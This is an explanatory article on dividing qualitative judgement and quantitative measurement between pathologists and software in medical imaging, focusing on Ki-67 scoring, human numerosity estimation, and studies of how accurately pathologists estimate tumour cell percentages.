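# Human judgement and machine measurement in medical imaging, and how to divide the work between them

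## Judging an image and measuring it

Medical imaging includes X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound of the heart, and the thin slices of tissue that pathologists study under a microscope or on a screen. Clinicians assess these images in two ways. Qualitative assessment means deciding what something in an image is or means, such as whether a cluster of cells is a tumour, or whether a dark patch is disease or a fold in the tissue. Quantitative assessment means measuring what is there, as a count, percentage, length, area, volume or intensity. A radiologist who recognises a nodule on a lung scan and then records its diameter does both in under a minute, and may not notice the change of task.

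The difference between judging an image and measuring it matters to anyone who wants to give part of the work to software, because different parts are hard for people and for programs. The distinction is also less clear than the definitions suggest, as with the Ki-67 index, a common test in breast cancer.

### One slide, one percentage

After a biopsy, laboratory staff preserve the sample in formalin, embed it in wax and cut a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They apply an antibody that binds to Ki-67, a protein found in cell nuclei in every phase of the cell cycle except the resting phase. A chemical reaction turns the nuclei that contain the protein brown, and a second dye colours the others blue. The Ki-67 index is the percentage of tumour cell nuclei that are brown. A high index points to a fast-growing tumour and a worse outlook, and oncologists may weigh it, along with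 tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes, when deciding whether a patient needs chemotherapy.

Calculating the Ki67 index takes a single division, but it is hard to decide which cells count as tumour and which nuclei count as brown. A section of breast tissue also holds supporting (stromal) cells, immune cells, dead tissue and often carcinoma in situ, which is cancer that has not yet broken out of the milk ducts. Some of these cells are dividing, so they stain brown too. The Ki67-QC international working group's *whole section scoring protocol (global method)* (2018) excludes everything except invasive tumour and counts any definite brown in the nucleus as positive, however faint, if it stands out from the background. A scorer still has to judge whether a pale brown nucleus on a slightly dirty slide meets that standard.

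For *Analytical validation of a standardized scoring protocol for Ki67*, Leung, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) sent stained sections from 30 breast cancers to 22 laboratories in 11 countries, then reviewed the cases with the largest disagreements. Some of the disagreement arose because laboratories had scored carcinoma in situ or stromal cells. These laboratories had made mistakes in recognizing which cells to score, but on the report the mistakes would have looked like errors in the percentage.

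### From region to threshold

Any such number involves five steps: choosing the region, detecting the objects in it, classifying them, counting or measuring them, and comparing the result with a treatment threshold. The steps are much the same for software. *A methodology to ensure and improve accuracy of Ki67 labelling index estimation* (2014) lists region selection, segmentation (drawing the outline of each object), characterisation and enumeration, all after the slide has been scanned. A pathologist takes the same steps at the microscope, but usually detects and classifies a nucleus in one glance.

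Choosing the region sounds like a preliminary, and it can move the result more than anything that follows. Pathologists have two main ways of doing it for Ki-67. In the hot-spot method they find the area with the densest brown staining and count there. In the global method they sample the whole tumour. The protocol from the Ki67-QC international working group has the scorer look over the slide at low magnification, estimate what share of the invasive tumour shows negligible, low, medium and high staining relative to the rest of that tumour, and pick up to four fields to represent those shares. The scorer then counts up to 100 tumour nuclei in each field, working along in rows like a typewriter. The unweighted score pools all the nuclei. The weighted score is

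weighted score = Σ (share of tumour in category *i* × percentage of positive nuclei in category *i*).

Suppose 60% of a tumour has low staining, with 5% of nuclei positive, and 40% has high staining, with 30% positive. The weighted score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15%. The protocol would assign two fields to each category, so the unweighted score would be (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5%. The weighted score depends on areas that someone estimated by eye.

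Boyaci, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Global scoring method of Ki67 immunohistochemistry in breast cancer demonstrates improved concordance*, show a tumour scored both ways. The hot spot gave 39%. Four fields chosen to represent the whole tumour gave 10%, 17%, 24% and 31%, for a global score of 20%. The two Stockholm clinics they studied changed their cutoffs when they changed method, but 39% is high and 20% is intermediate under both sets of cutoffs, so the choice of region explains the whole shift for this tumour. The category can affect care, because Stockholm's guideline recommends a gene-expression test for some patients with intermediate scores. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of Ki-67 counting methods in luminal Breast Cancer*, took 20 tumours with average counts of 11.9% to 17.0%, all "low" against that method's cutoff of 18%. The hot-spot method gave 16 of them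 scores of 21.5% to 31.0%, which it classes as "high". They had picked these tumours from near the cutoff, and across all 493 in the study, as Boyaci and colleagues note, the two methods did not differ significantly in how they sorted tumours into low and high. Two people who both use the hot spot can also get different scores. In one biopsy that Leung and colleagues examined, the score was either 8.6% or 26%, depending on a very slight difference in where the scorer placed the hot spot.

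Both methods are valid, but one describes the fastest-growing part of the tumour and the other describes the tumour as a whole. Which of these should guide treatment is a medical question that more careful counting cannot answer.

In the last step, a threshold turns the percentage back into a category. Nielsen, Leung and colleagues set out the position of the International Ki67 in Breast Cancer Working Group, formed in 2011 to standardise the test, in *Assessment of Ki67 in Breast Cancer*. In early hormone-sensitive cancers with little or no spread to the lymph nodes, the group accepts a Ki67 index of 5% or less as grounds for withholding chemotherapy and 30% or more as grounds for giving it. It advises against using the index to decide when the value falls between these thresholds, because laboratories disagree too much in that range.

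Drug rules have nevertheless set cutoffs within that gap. The American licence for the breast cancer drug abemaciclib required an index of at least 20% until the FDA (2023) dropped that condition in March 2023. Meeting the same cutoff was one way for patients with medium-sized, grade 2 tumours and no lymph node involvement to qualify for the trial of a similar drug, ribociclib, according to ecancer's *NICE recommends ribociclib for eligible HR+/HER2- early breast cancer patients*. NICE, England's health technology body, relied on that trial when it recommended ribociclib for early cancers at high risk of recurrence (*Ribociclib with an aromatase inhibitor for adjuvant treatment*, 2025).

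If 76 of 400 nuclei are judged brown, the result is 19%, and eight more would raise it to 21%. Whether eight faint nuclei are brown is a qualitative judgement, and it can move a patient across a 20% cutoff.

Some clinicians hope that measurement will relieve them of such judgements. In *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*, a 2024 interview study, one pathologist described two colleagues who disagree over whether a slightly enlarged nucleus is malignant or merely reacting to irritation. The pathologist suggested that a computer could settle the disagreement by measuring the nucleus and its chromatin (the packed DNA inside it). A computer could supply the measurements, but someone would first have to establish which values indicate cancer, using cases that people had already classified.

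### Which steps are hard, and for whom

Peter Bankhead, who created the open-source pathology program QuPath, argues in *Developing image analysis methods for digital pathology* (2022) that detection and classification are the most difficult and error-prone steps for a program in most quantitative analyses. The program misses real objects and accepts false ones, particularly where the slide contains artefacts or cells that resemble the target. Once it has identified the objects, counting them is often computationally trivial. Bankhead calls this largely "an inversion of a human pathologist's skillset". An experienced pathologist may reliably pick out the right structures and ignore similar-looking ones, but cannot feasibly count a million cells or mark out exactly one square millimetre by eye. Bankhead infers that combining the two may work best, for example by having a person choose a region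 that avoids areas where the program is likely to make mistakes.

Conway, O'Shea and colleagues had already written in 2006, in *The development and validation of the Virtual Tissue Matrix*, that human observers are excellent at classifying objects but "inherently poor at quantifying intensities and areas". They had built a website for viewing and scoring tissue microarrays, which are slides carrying many small cores of tissue from different patients. Two reviewers scored 183 cores of bladder tissue, and their agreement on how much of each core was tumour was very low, both on screen and at the microscope.

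That result gives the claim only modest support. The scoring form split the amount of tumour into 10% bands, and narrow bands produce disagreement at every boundary. One of the two reviewers was a scientist, not a pathologist, and Conway and colleagues conceded that this reviewer may not have distinguished tumour from normal tissue accurately. If so, some of the apparent errors in estimating the amount of tumour came from misidentifying tissue.

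Bankhead's statement comes from a review and rests on experience of building and using such programs more than on any single experiment. It makes two separate empirical claims, one about people and one about software, and either could be false while the other is true. He also hedges it ("largely", "may"), and he does not treat software's numbers as objective merely because a machine produced them. He points out that pathologists asked to outline the same tumour draw different contours, each defensible for some purpose and each enclosing a different area. A program can measure the area inside any of these contours very precisely, but the result depends on which contour it is given.

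### Three kinds of AI

The claim applies to programs that find things and count them. Much of what is now called AI in medical imaging works differently, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of program.

Measuring software finds defined, visible objects in an image, such as cell nuclei, and counts or measures them. It may find them with a neural network or with much older techniques. Its distinguishing feature is that a knowledgeable person can lay its marks over the image and check whether it outlined the right cells and classified the right ones as brown.

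An image classifier assigns a label or risk score to an image without reporting a measurement of any visible object. Bankhead cites an early model that used slides of lung cancer to predict whether the tumour carried mutations in six commonly mutated genes. A pathologist cannot confirm such a prediction by looking at the slide, so trust has to come from large validation studies on varied data, helped by maps of the regions that most influenced the prediction. Other classifiers, such as those that assign a Gleason grade, the standard grade for prostate cancer, are easier to check because pathologists can grade the same slides themselves.

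A vision-language model is a general model that takes images and text and answers in text, like the models behind popular chatbots. If it is given a picture of a stained slide and asked for the Ki-67 index, it may reply with a percentage. The reply resembles the output of measuring software, but it comes with no marked nuclei to inspect.

*ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, draws a related distinction, made by a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. Class A systems quantify an established marker, class B systems infer a known marker indirectly, and class C systems predict a patient's outcome or response to treatment. Most measuring software belongs in class A, and most class B and C systems are image classifiers. The two divisions don't match exactly, because the ESMO classes depend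 on what a system predicts and not on whether anyone can check its marks. A network that scored an established marker without showing which cells it had used would still fall in class A.

### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Assessing how well a person or program measures requires a reference standard, which is the value a study treats as true, such as a hand count of every nucleus in a field. Bias is how far the average estimate is above or below the reference standard, and spread is the standard deviation of repeated estimates. If the true index is 20% and a scorer reports 24%, 25% and 26%, the bias is 5 percentage points and the spread is 1. A scorer who reports 12%, 20% and 28% has no bias and a spread of 8. A known, steady bias can be subtracted, but reducing spread requires more or better measurements. In the study by Leung and colleagues, much of the disagreement that remained between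 laboratories was steady bias, with some scoring consistently high and others consistently low.

Often there is no reference standard, and researchers can only measure how well scorers agree with each other. For numerical ratings they use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the cases, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the working group first had expert laboratories score the same stained slides, each by its own method, the ICC was 0.71. The group then introduced a standard way of counting and an online exercise that trained scorers on which cells to include and how brown a cell must be to count as positive. Nielsen and colleagues report that the ICC in the next study was 0.92. Because the group introduced the counting method and the training together, nobody can say how much each contributed, but the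 remedy did include practice in recognising the cells to count.

The ICC can be high even when laboratories disagree in ways that matter to patients, because differences of a few points look small when the tumours range from almost no staining to almost complete staining. The ICC was 0.87 for the biopsies scored by 22 laboratories. Yet 19 of the 30 tumours received a score between 10% and 20% from at least one laboratory, and none of those 19 received a score in that range from every laboratory.

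Kappa does a similar job for categories, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If two pathologists each call half of all tumours "high", they will agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Nielsen and colleagues give about the same figure for Ki-67 categories in the 10% to 20% range.

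When the truth is known, a yes-or-no test can be judged by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly classifies as negative. Patel and Jawalkar (2026), in *Ki-67 Quantification in Breast Cancer*, tested how well the global Ki-67 score identified high-grade tumours among 53 breast cancers, and found a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 53%. The score produced no false positives but missed nearly half of the high-grade tumours. Its overall accuracy was still 85% because most of the tumours were not high-grade. A lower cutoff would detect more high-grade tumours but might produce some false positives.

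## Why people estimate quantities poorly by eye

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons tested how well he could judge the number of beans in a box. He made no errors with four beans or fewer, but grew less accurate as the number rose (Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami, 2008, *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*). Psychologists have since repeated the test many times, usually with dots on a screen, and have measured both the bias and the spread of people's estimates. Most of their participants are young volunteers who see each display for less than a second. The results therefore apply to quick estimates, such as when a pathologist glances at a field and says "about 20%", and not to careful counting.

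### From exact numbers to estimates

Psychologists call the immediate, error-free recognition of up to about four items subitizing. In *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed 13 people coloured dots for half a second. With one to four dots of a single colour, they were wrong less than 3% of the time. When dots of other colours also appeared, they were wrong 8% to 37% of the time, and learning the target colour in advance did not restore their accuracy. In *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss when people compared two small groups shown together, but not when they saw one group after the other.

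In a further experiment in the 2020 paper, the target kept the same colour and shape through a whole block of trials, and performance was near-perfect again. A pathologist who spends a morning looking for brown nuclei among blue ones on Ki-67 slides is closer to that situation than to the earlier experiment. Distraction also causes errors. Vetter and colleagues found that participants made more of them, even with one to four items, when they had to watch for a coloured pattern at the same time.

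They took this as evidence that people use the same mechanism for small and large numbers. An imprecise sense of number could still tell three items from four, because the two differ by a quarter or more. Other researchers treat subitizing as a separate ability, and the 2020 experiments support this view because estimates for small groups showed almost no spread. The dispute matters little to a pathologist, since a microscope field can hold hundreds of nuclei.

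Above about four items, people who cannot count have to estimate, and the spread of their estimates grows roughly in proportion to the number. This is Weber's law:

spread = w × N,

where N is the number of items and w, the Weber fraction, describes how imprecise the person is. In *Similarly oriented objects appear more numerous*, 33 people estimated sets of 8 to 32 items, and the spread was about 0.19 of the average estimate for all but the smallest set. Liu and colleagues found values between 0.15 and 0.31 for 6 to 28 dots, depending on how many colours were on the screen. People also differ from one another. When participants in *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* judged which of two sets had more dots, w averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between people.

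### Two hundred cells at a glance

Suppose a field contains 200 cells. *Quantum spin models for numerosity perception* puts the error of human estimates at about 20% for sets of up to 200, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 × 200 = 40 cells. If the estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, about a third of them will be below 160 or above 240.

Weber's law is only approximate. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which adults estimated 10 to 80 dots. The spread of their estimates grew somewhat more slowly than the number of dots. A strictly proportional fit gave w = 0.24, which would mean a spread of 48 for 200 cells. A slightly curved fit, spread = 0.32 × N^0.91, would give 40. Both figures extrapolate well beyond 80 dots, but either would be a large error.

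Estimates are also biased. In the experiment with 8 to 32 items, participants slightly overestimated the smaller sets and underestimated the larger ones, answering 25 on average for 32 items. If the shortfall for 200 cells were the same in proportion, the average estimate would be about 157. The bias reverses when people have to produce a given number of items themselves. *A common metric magnitude system for the perception and production of numerosity* found that they made too many.

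The Italian psychologist Silvia De Marchi reported in 1929 that people who underestimate tend to do so most of the time (cited in Bertamini, 2023, *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity*). But the bias changes with the size of the set, so a single correction would not work for both a sparse field and a crowded one. De Marchi also noticed that telling people the exact number in advance did not change how numerous the set looked.

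Pathologists usually need to estimate a percentage. The closest laboratory equivalent comes from a study of words such as "likely", *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, in which van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) asked 50 people what percentage of 100 marbles in a picture were red. The answers fitted a Weber fraction of 0.35. With 20 red marbles, that implies a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so roughly a third of the answers would be below 13% or above 27%. The marbles were all in view and plainly red or black, whereas someone scoring a stained slide also has to decide which cells are tumour and which are brown.

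### When items merge into texture

Estimating the number of items depends on seeing them as separate. Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2018), in *Psychophysical evidence for the number sense*, put the limit at about 0.3 dots per square degree of visual angle, or 30 dots in a square 10 degrees across. Above that density, people respond to the texture of the whole patch, and this change happens at a lower density at the edge of vision than at the centre. At 57 cm from a screen, one degree covers about a centimetre, so 200 nuclei in a square 20 cm across would exceed the limit, at 0.5 per square degree.

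The one advantage of judging by texture is that the spread grows with the square root of the number, so it shrinks relative to the total. Testolin and McClelland's model fitted the data better when they added a switch to texture. Their formula for dense displays, 1.76 × √N, would give a spread of only 25 for 200 cells. People can therefore be quite good at saying which of two crowded patches is denser. Finding a Ki-67 hot spot is a comparison of that kind, and may well be easier than estimating a percentage for the hot spot afterwards.

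When people infer number from texture, the area it covers distorts their estimate. Burr and colleagues report that, at high densities, a larger patch can seem to contain more dots than a smaller one with the same number.

Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of sparser displays. Cicchini, Anobile and Burr (2016), in *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in humans*, argue that people sense number directly. Participants picked the odd one out of three displays without being told what to compare. With about 24 dots, they were six times as sensitive to a change in number as to a change in area and density that left the number the same. With 128 dots, the ratio fell to 1.8.

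Negen (2025), in *Number blindness in human vision*, reached the opposite conclusion, that people see density directly and work out number from density and area. Participants chose the larger of two rectangles, and in some trials the larger one also held proportionally more dots. If people sensed number independently of area, the dots would have given them a second clue. They did no better with the dots, even after an explanation, reminders and feedback on every trial.

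An illusion provides evidence for the first view. In *Number comparison under the Ebbinghaus illusion*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) surrounded patches of dots with large or small circles, which changed the apparent width of the patches by about a quarter. The illusion did not affect judgements of number when the dots were scattered at random, but it did when they formed a regular pattern. Nuclei in tissue can be scattered or arranged in rows and glands, so misjudging area may affect the count in some tissues and not in others.

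### Further errors in clinical scoring

*The Gold Standard Paradox in Digital Image Analysis* (2017), a review by Aeffner and colleagues, discusses the visual and cognitive traps that affect pathologists' scores. The paradox is that laboratories test measuring software against those scores, although they want the software partly because the scores have known biases. *Automated PD-L1 Scoring Using Artificial Intelligence* lists several of these traps, including illusions of size and colour, avoidance of extreme values, a preference for certain numbers, and the influence of previous cases.

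Scorers make some errors because they judge area when asked about number. Before genetic testing, a pathologist often estimates the tumour cell percentage, the share of all cells in the tissue that are tumour cells. Tumour cells are usually larger than lymphocytes, the small immune cells that often surround them. Suppose a sample contains 30 tumour cells and 70 lymphocytes, and each tumour cell covers four times the area of a lymphocyte. The tumour cells then make up 30% of the cells but 63% of the cell area (120 of 190 units). A scorer who judges by area could report double the true figure.

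Scorers may notice area first and report it as if it were a count. This is likelier than a general tendency to see larger objects as more numerous. In *Effects of perceptual variables on numerosity comparison in 5–6-year-olds and adults*, adults slightly underestimated the number of larger dots.

The number of objects can also bias people's judgement of area. When Cicchini and colleagues asked people to compare areas, the number of dots influenced the answers about as much as the area did. Some clinical scores are based on area, including one for PD-L1, a protein that doctors test for to help choose patients for immunotherapy. This score is the area of stained immune cells as a percentage of the tumour area. Four investigators agreed far less on this score than on the percentage of tumour cells that were stained.

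People also underestimate the number of objects when some are joined. When lines join pairs of dots in a set of 20, people see about 15, according to Burr and colleagues, because the eye treats each joined pair as one object. The effect is weaker in dense displays. Nuclei in a tumour often touch or overlap, so people probably undercount them on slides too, although the experiments used only dots and lines.

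The surroundings also affect how dark a stain looks. Through lateral inhibition, the visual system exaggerates differences between neighbouring areas, so a moderately brown nucleus looks darker among pale nuclei than among dark ones. Colour assimilation has the opposite effect, making an area look more like the colour next to it. Either effect can change whether an observer counts a faint nucleus as positive.

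Coarse scoring scales also hide differences. *Comparison of Semi-Quantitative Scoring and Artificial Intelligence Aided Digital Image Analysis* includes two images that every observer scored as 2, although their measured darkness was 110 and 123 on a scale of 0 to 255. This result comes from the scoring scale rather than a visual illusion, since any scale with only a few steps will group unequal stains together.

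Rounding loses information in the same way. A scorer who rounds to the nearest ten will report 20% for anything from 15% to just under 25%. If true values are spread evenly, this adds an error of about 2.9 percentage points. Rounding does more harm when the treatment threshold is a round number. With a cutoff of 20%, a tumour at 16% would meet the threshold only because its score was rounded up. Scorers who avoid extremes will also report too few values near 0% and 100%.

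Earlier cases can change how the next one looks. In work that Burr and colleagues describe, a set of 50 dots could look like as few as 25 after people viewed a dense display, and as many as 100 after a sparse one. A quarter of a second of exposure worked as well as four seconds, and repeated exposures made the effect stronger. It occurred only when the new dots appeared in the same place on the screen as the earlier display. A pathologist scrolling through a slide also sees one field after another in the same place. A number displayed by a program can instead draw the next score towards it, and a remembered score may do the same.

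Expectation can affect which cells a pathologist looks at. Bombari, Mora and colleagues (2012), in *What Was I Thinking?*, asked 20 pathologists to grade the nuclei in 20 prostate cancers. Each set of nuclei appeared twice, once against a background of low-grade tumour and once against high-grade tumour. The background shifted the grades of all 20 pathologists. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at large, dark and irregular nuclei when the background was high-grade. Although they were grading nuclei rather than counting them, an estimate of quantity made from a few fixations would have the same weakness, because the nuclei looked at are not a fair sample.

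Replacing the microscope with a screen does not solve these problems, and *Decoding (digital) histopathology* warns that it may sometimes make them worse.

### Sampling error

Someone who chooses cells fairly and counts them perfectly will still get a different answer each time, because each sample contains different cells. This is sampling error, and it has nothing to do with eyesight. Its usual measure is the standard error, the spread of results that repeated samples would give. For a percentage it is

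standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the true proportion and n is the number of cells counted. If the true Ki-67 index is 20%, counting 100 cells gives √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Counting 400 cells gives 2 points, and counting 2,000 gives 0.9. Halving the error takes four times as many cells.

Perceptual error doesn't shrink in this way. If the 7-point spread from the marble experiment is independent of sampling error, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Estimates from a glance at 100 cells would then have a total spread of √(7² + 4²), or about 8 points, and estimates from a glance at 2,000 cells would still have a spread of about 7. Looking at more tissue therefore improves a count much more than it improves an estimate by eye.

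The formula assumes that each cell is an independent draw from the tumour. Dividing cells often occur in clusters, so a second cell from the same field adds less information than one from elsewhere. The Stockholm tumour described earlier had four fields with scores of 10%, 17%, 24% and 31%. If each field held 100 nuclei, the formula would give a standard error of 2 points. But the four scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, so if the fields were a random sample, the standard error of their average would be 9 / √4, or 4.5 points. The clinic had chosen the fields to represent the whole tumour, which should reduce the error somewhat. Even so, counting another 100 nuclei would usually help more in a new field than in one already scored.

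### What training and slow counting can repair

Feedback can correct much of the bias. In the experiment with 10 to 80 dots that Testolin and McClelland reanalysed, participants were told the correct number whenever they were wrong, and their average estimates stayed close to the correct numbers. The spread of their estimates was still about a quarter of the number of dots.

Practice has a more limited effect. In 2020 experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants improved over a session of a few hundred trials when the target always looked the same, but not when it kept changing. The displays contained at most seven targets, so the results cannot show how years at a microscope affect estimates of hundreds of cells. People with strong general numerical ability still seem to follow Weber's law. In *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense*, the spread of answers grew in proportion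 to the number for both mathematics students and a control group, except with the largest sets, where the experiment limited their answers. The sense of number does improve with age until about 30, according to *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*.

Training like the Ki-67 working group's online exercise teaches scorers which cells to count, not how to estimate their number.

An easy way to improve an estimate is to divide the field into smaller parts, estimate each one and add up the results. In the experiment with 8 to 32 items, people judged 10 items as 10.6 on average, with a spread of 2.1. Twenty such groups would add up to an estimate of 212 for 200 cells. If the errors were independent, the total spread would be √20 × 2.1, or about 9, compared with 40 for a single glance. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a person who tends to guess high will do so in every part.

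Slow counting removes the perceptual error in judging number if the scorer keeps a tally and works through the field in a fixed order to avoid missing cells or counting them twice. It also removes the temptation to round. At one nucleus per second, counting 100 nuclei takes under two minutes, 400 takes nearly seven, and 2,000 takes more than half an hour. Going from 400 to 2,000 adds about 27 minutes and lowers the standard error at a true value of 20% from 2 percentage points to 0.9, or by less if the cells are clustered. Counting more nuclei does not correct for a badly chosen region or for disagreement between scorers over whether a pale nucleus is brown or blue.

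## How accurately clinicians count and measure

Unlike a psychologist who shows people 200 dots, a researcher who shows clinicians a stained slide usually doesn't know the correct answer, so most studies of clinical measurement can only compare one clinician with another. Tumour cell percentage is the main exception. Several research groups have counted the cells by hand in the same tissue that pathologists had judged by eye, so it is the best task for measuring the pathologists' errors.

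Before a laboratory extracts DNA from a tumour to look for mutations, a pathologist routinely marks the tumour on a slide stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard purple and pink dyes, and estimates what percentage of the cells inside the mark are tumour cells. Many laboratories want at least 20%, because normal cells dilute the tumour's DNA.

### Estimates against a hand count

Smits and colleagues (2014), in *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists*, asked nine pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a pre-marked area on each of 47 lung tumour slides. The pathologists chose from 11 bands, most of them ten percentage points wide. The highest and lowest estimates for a slide were 6.3 bands apart on average. Estimates differed from the hand count by 2 bands on average, and a third were off by 3 or more. The most accurate pathologist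 was off by an average of 1.5 bands and the least accurate by 3.1.

The errors went in both directions. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer* (Hamilton, Wang and colleagues, 2015), 45% of the estimates were too high and 14% were correct, which leaves about 41% too low. An earlier, larger study, *A Prospective, Multi-Institutional Diagnostic Trial to Determine Pathologist Accuracy* (Viray, Li and colleagues, 2013), used a College of American Pathologists survey to compare 194 laboratories' estimates for ten images of colon tissue with full hand counts. The average estimates were fairly accurate, but individual laboratories differed widely. Errors can cancel out across 194 estimates of the same image, whereas a patient's sample usually gets one estimate from one pathologist.

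Wide spread in estimates does the most harm in samples with few tumour cells. Pathologists in the Smits study made 72 estimates of samples that fell below 20% by hand count, and in 27 of these (38%) they wrongly judged that the sample had enough tumour cells. *External quality assessment identifies training needs to determine the neoplastic cell content* (2018), which covers a European quality scheme for colorectal cancer, describes the number of overestimates in samples under 30% as "alarmingly high". The scale partly explains these overestimates, because an estimate for a sample with 8% tumour cells can be at most 8 points too low but up to 92 points too high.

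The European scheme collected 5,776 observations between 2011 and 2017, and the highest and lowest estimates for a sample were on average 51 to 78 points apart. This gap overstates pathologists' typical error, because it widens as more people take part and a single careless answer can determine its size. The average error of two bands in the Smits study is a better guide to the likely error for one patient's sample.

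Averages can be wrong too. For L’Imperio, Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024), in *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis*, two lung pathologists classified and counted the cells in 121 lung cancer samples from a hospital in Monza, Italy. The researchers compared this count with estimates from three readers: the molecular pathologist whose figure had gone into each patient's report, a second pathologist and a trainee. The average percentages were:

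| Type of sample | Molecular pathologist | Second pathologist | Trainee | Hand count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical specimens | 56 | 59 | 61 | 32 |
| Small biopsies | 60 | 52 | 53 | 33 |
| Cell blocks | 61 | 36 | 36 | 38 |
| All samples | 59 | 48 | 50 | 34 |

The readers agreed with each other much better than with the count. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.59 between pairs of readers and reached 0.83 between the second pathologist and the trainee. Against the count, it was between 0.26 and 0.28 for every reader. In most samples all three overestimated the amount of tumour, probably because they were judging the area it covered, and a shared bias like this raises agreement without improving accuracy.

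Subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate would not have solved the problem. In cell blocks, which are loose cells gathered into a pellet and set in wax, the second pathologist and the trainee had almost no bias, averaging 36% when the true figure was 38%. But their errors on individual samples were large, so their weighted kappas against the count were only 0.39 and 0.34.

A follow-up, *The routine use of a digital tool for the tumor cell fraction* (L'Imperio, Capitoli and colleagues, 2025), asked 12 experienced pathologists from several countries to assess 30 images from the same hospital. They also tended to overestimate the percentage of tumour cells, but fairly often underestimated the number. When asked whether each image contained at least 100 living tumour cells, another common minimum for genetic testing, they answered "fewer than 100" 61 times out of 360, about a sixth, although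 every image contained at least 170. Of those 61 answers, 45 concerned cell blocks. Some pathologists may have left out cells that looked dead, but people also underestimate the number of dots in large sets.

Only two of the 30 images, both of surgical specimens, had less than 20% tumour cells by hand count, one with 8% and the other with 15%. The 12 pathologists gave only 14 answers below 20% for all surgical specimens, so at least 10 of their 24 answers for these two images (42%) were 20% or higher and would have passed a sample that should have failed. That is close to the 38% in the Smits study, but the errors were partly due to the answer form, which offered only steps of ten, so pathologists had to choose between 10% and 20% for the 15% image.

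In the Monza studies, different people did the counting and the estimating, so a disagreement about which cells were tumour would look like an error in quantity. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* (Aydın Mericoz, Kulac and Fırat, 2026) came close to removing this problem. Three pathologists looked at 50 fields from smears of lymph node samples, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and sorted them into five bands by proportion of tumour cells. One of the three, a cell specialist with more than 20 years' experience, then printed the images and counted the cells, which averaged 84 per field.

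Her estimates matched her own counts in 36 of the 50 fields, for a kappa of 0.64. She presumably applied much the same definition of a tumour cell both times, so most of the 14 mismatches probably came from estimating. The other two pathologists had kappas of 0.69 and 0.52 against her count. These results are a good deal better than those from Monza, although the wide bands helped, since anything from 21% to 50% counted as the same answer.

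### Estimates against other estimates

Even without an exact count to check against, disagreement between clinicians sets a minimum on their error. If two pathologists' estimates are 40 points apart, at least one is off by 20 points or more. Clinicians who agree can still all be far from the truth, as the three readers in Monza showed.

Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, report the results of ASTRAL, a study of 204 lung cancer samples from ordinary care at 11 sites in Japan. They compared the local pathologist's estimate of the percentage of tumor cells in each sample with that of a committee of three molecular pathologists, who settled their differences by discussion. The ICC was 0.588. The two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other for 61% of samples and more than 20 points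 apart for 20%. In one case the local pathologist estimated 80% and the committee 20%.

The local estimate was higher than the committee's in half the samples and lower in about a third. This does not prove that local pathologists overestimate, because the committee also judged by eye. If the committee shared the bias of the Monza readers, the local pathologists were further from the truth than the comparison suggests. The local pathologists used glass slides and the committee used scanned images, which may have added to the disagreement.

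Hamilton and colleagues found even less agreement when two pathologists estimated the tumour percentage on 136 lung cancer slides. The estimates had a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and differed by more than 20 percentage points on 37% of the slides. Some of the researchers worked for a software company, and the paper presents a program as the remedy, so they had an interest in the result. However, their smaller test against hand counts gave results similar to other groups' findings. Four pathologists estimated the percentage on ten images, and only half of their estimates were within 10 points of the count.

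In the same paper, two pathologists independently outlined the tumour on 15 of the slides. Their outlines overlapped by 68% to 98%, and most of the differences were minor. Overlap and correlation can't be compared directly, but these pathologists evidently had less trouble agreeing on where the tumour was than on what share of the cells it made up.

Laboratories disagree partly because they are estimating different things. Rice (2023), reporting in the magazine *CAP Today* on a talk by the pathologist Joel Moncur, describes a survey of 57 laboratories. Seventy per cent compared the number of tumour cells with the number of all cells, which is the right method because DNA content follows the number of cells. But 28% compared areas, and these laboratories were much more likely to overestimate. Most laboratories left out carcinoma in situ, while 17.5% included it. In one breast sample that was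 mainly carcinoma in situ, invasive cancer made up only 3% of the cells, so the estimate depended on whether a laboratory included the carcinoma in situ. A written definition can remove this kind of disagreement even if pathologists get no better at judging quantities by eye. The title of *Adequately defining tumor cell proportion in tissue samples for molecular testing* (2016) indicates that a clear definition brings their estimates closer together.

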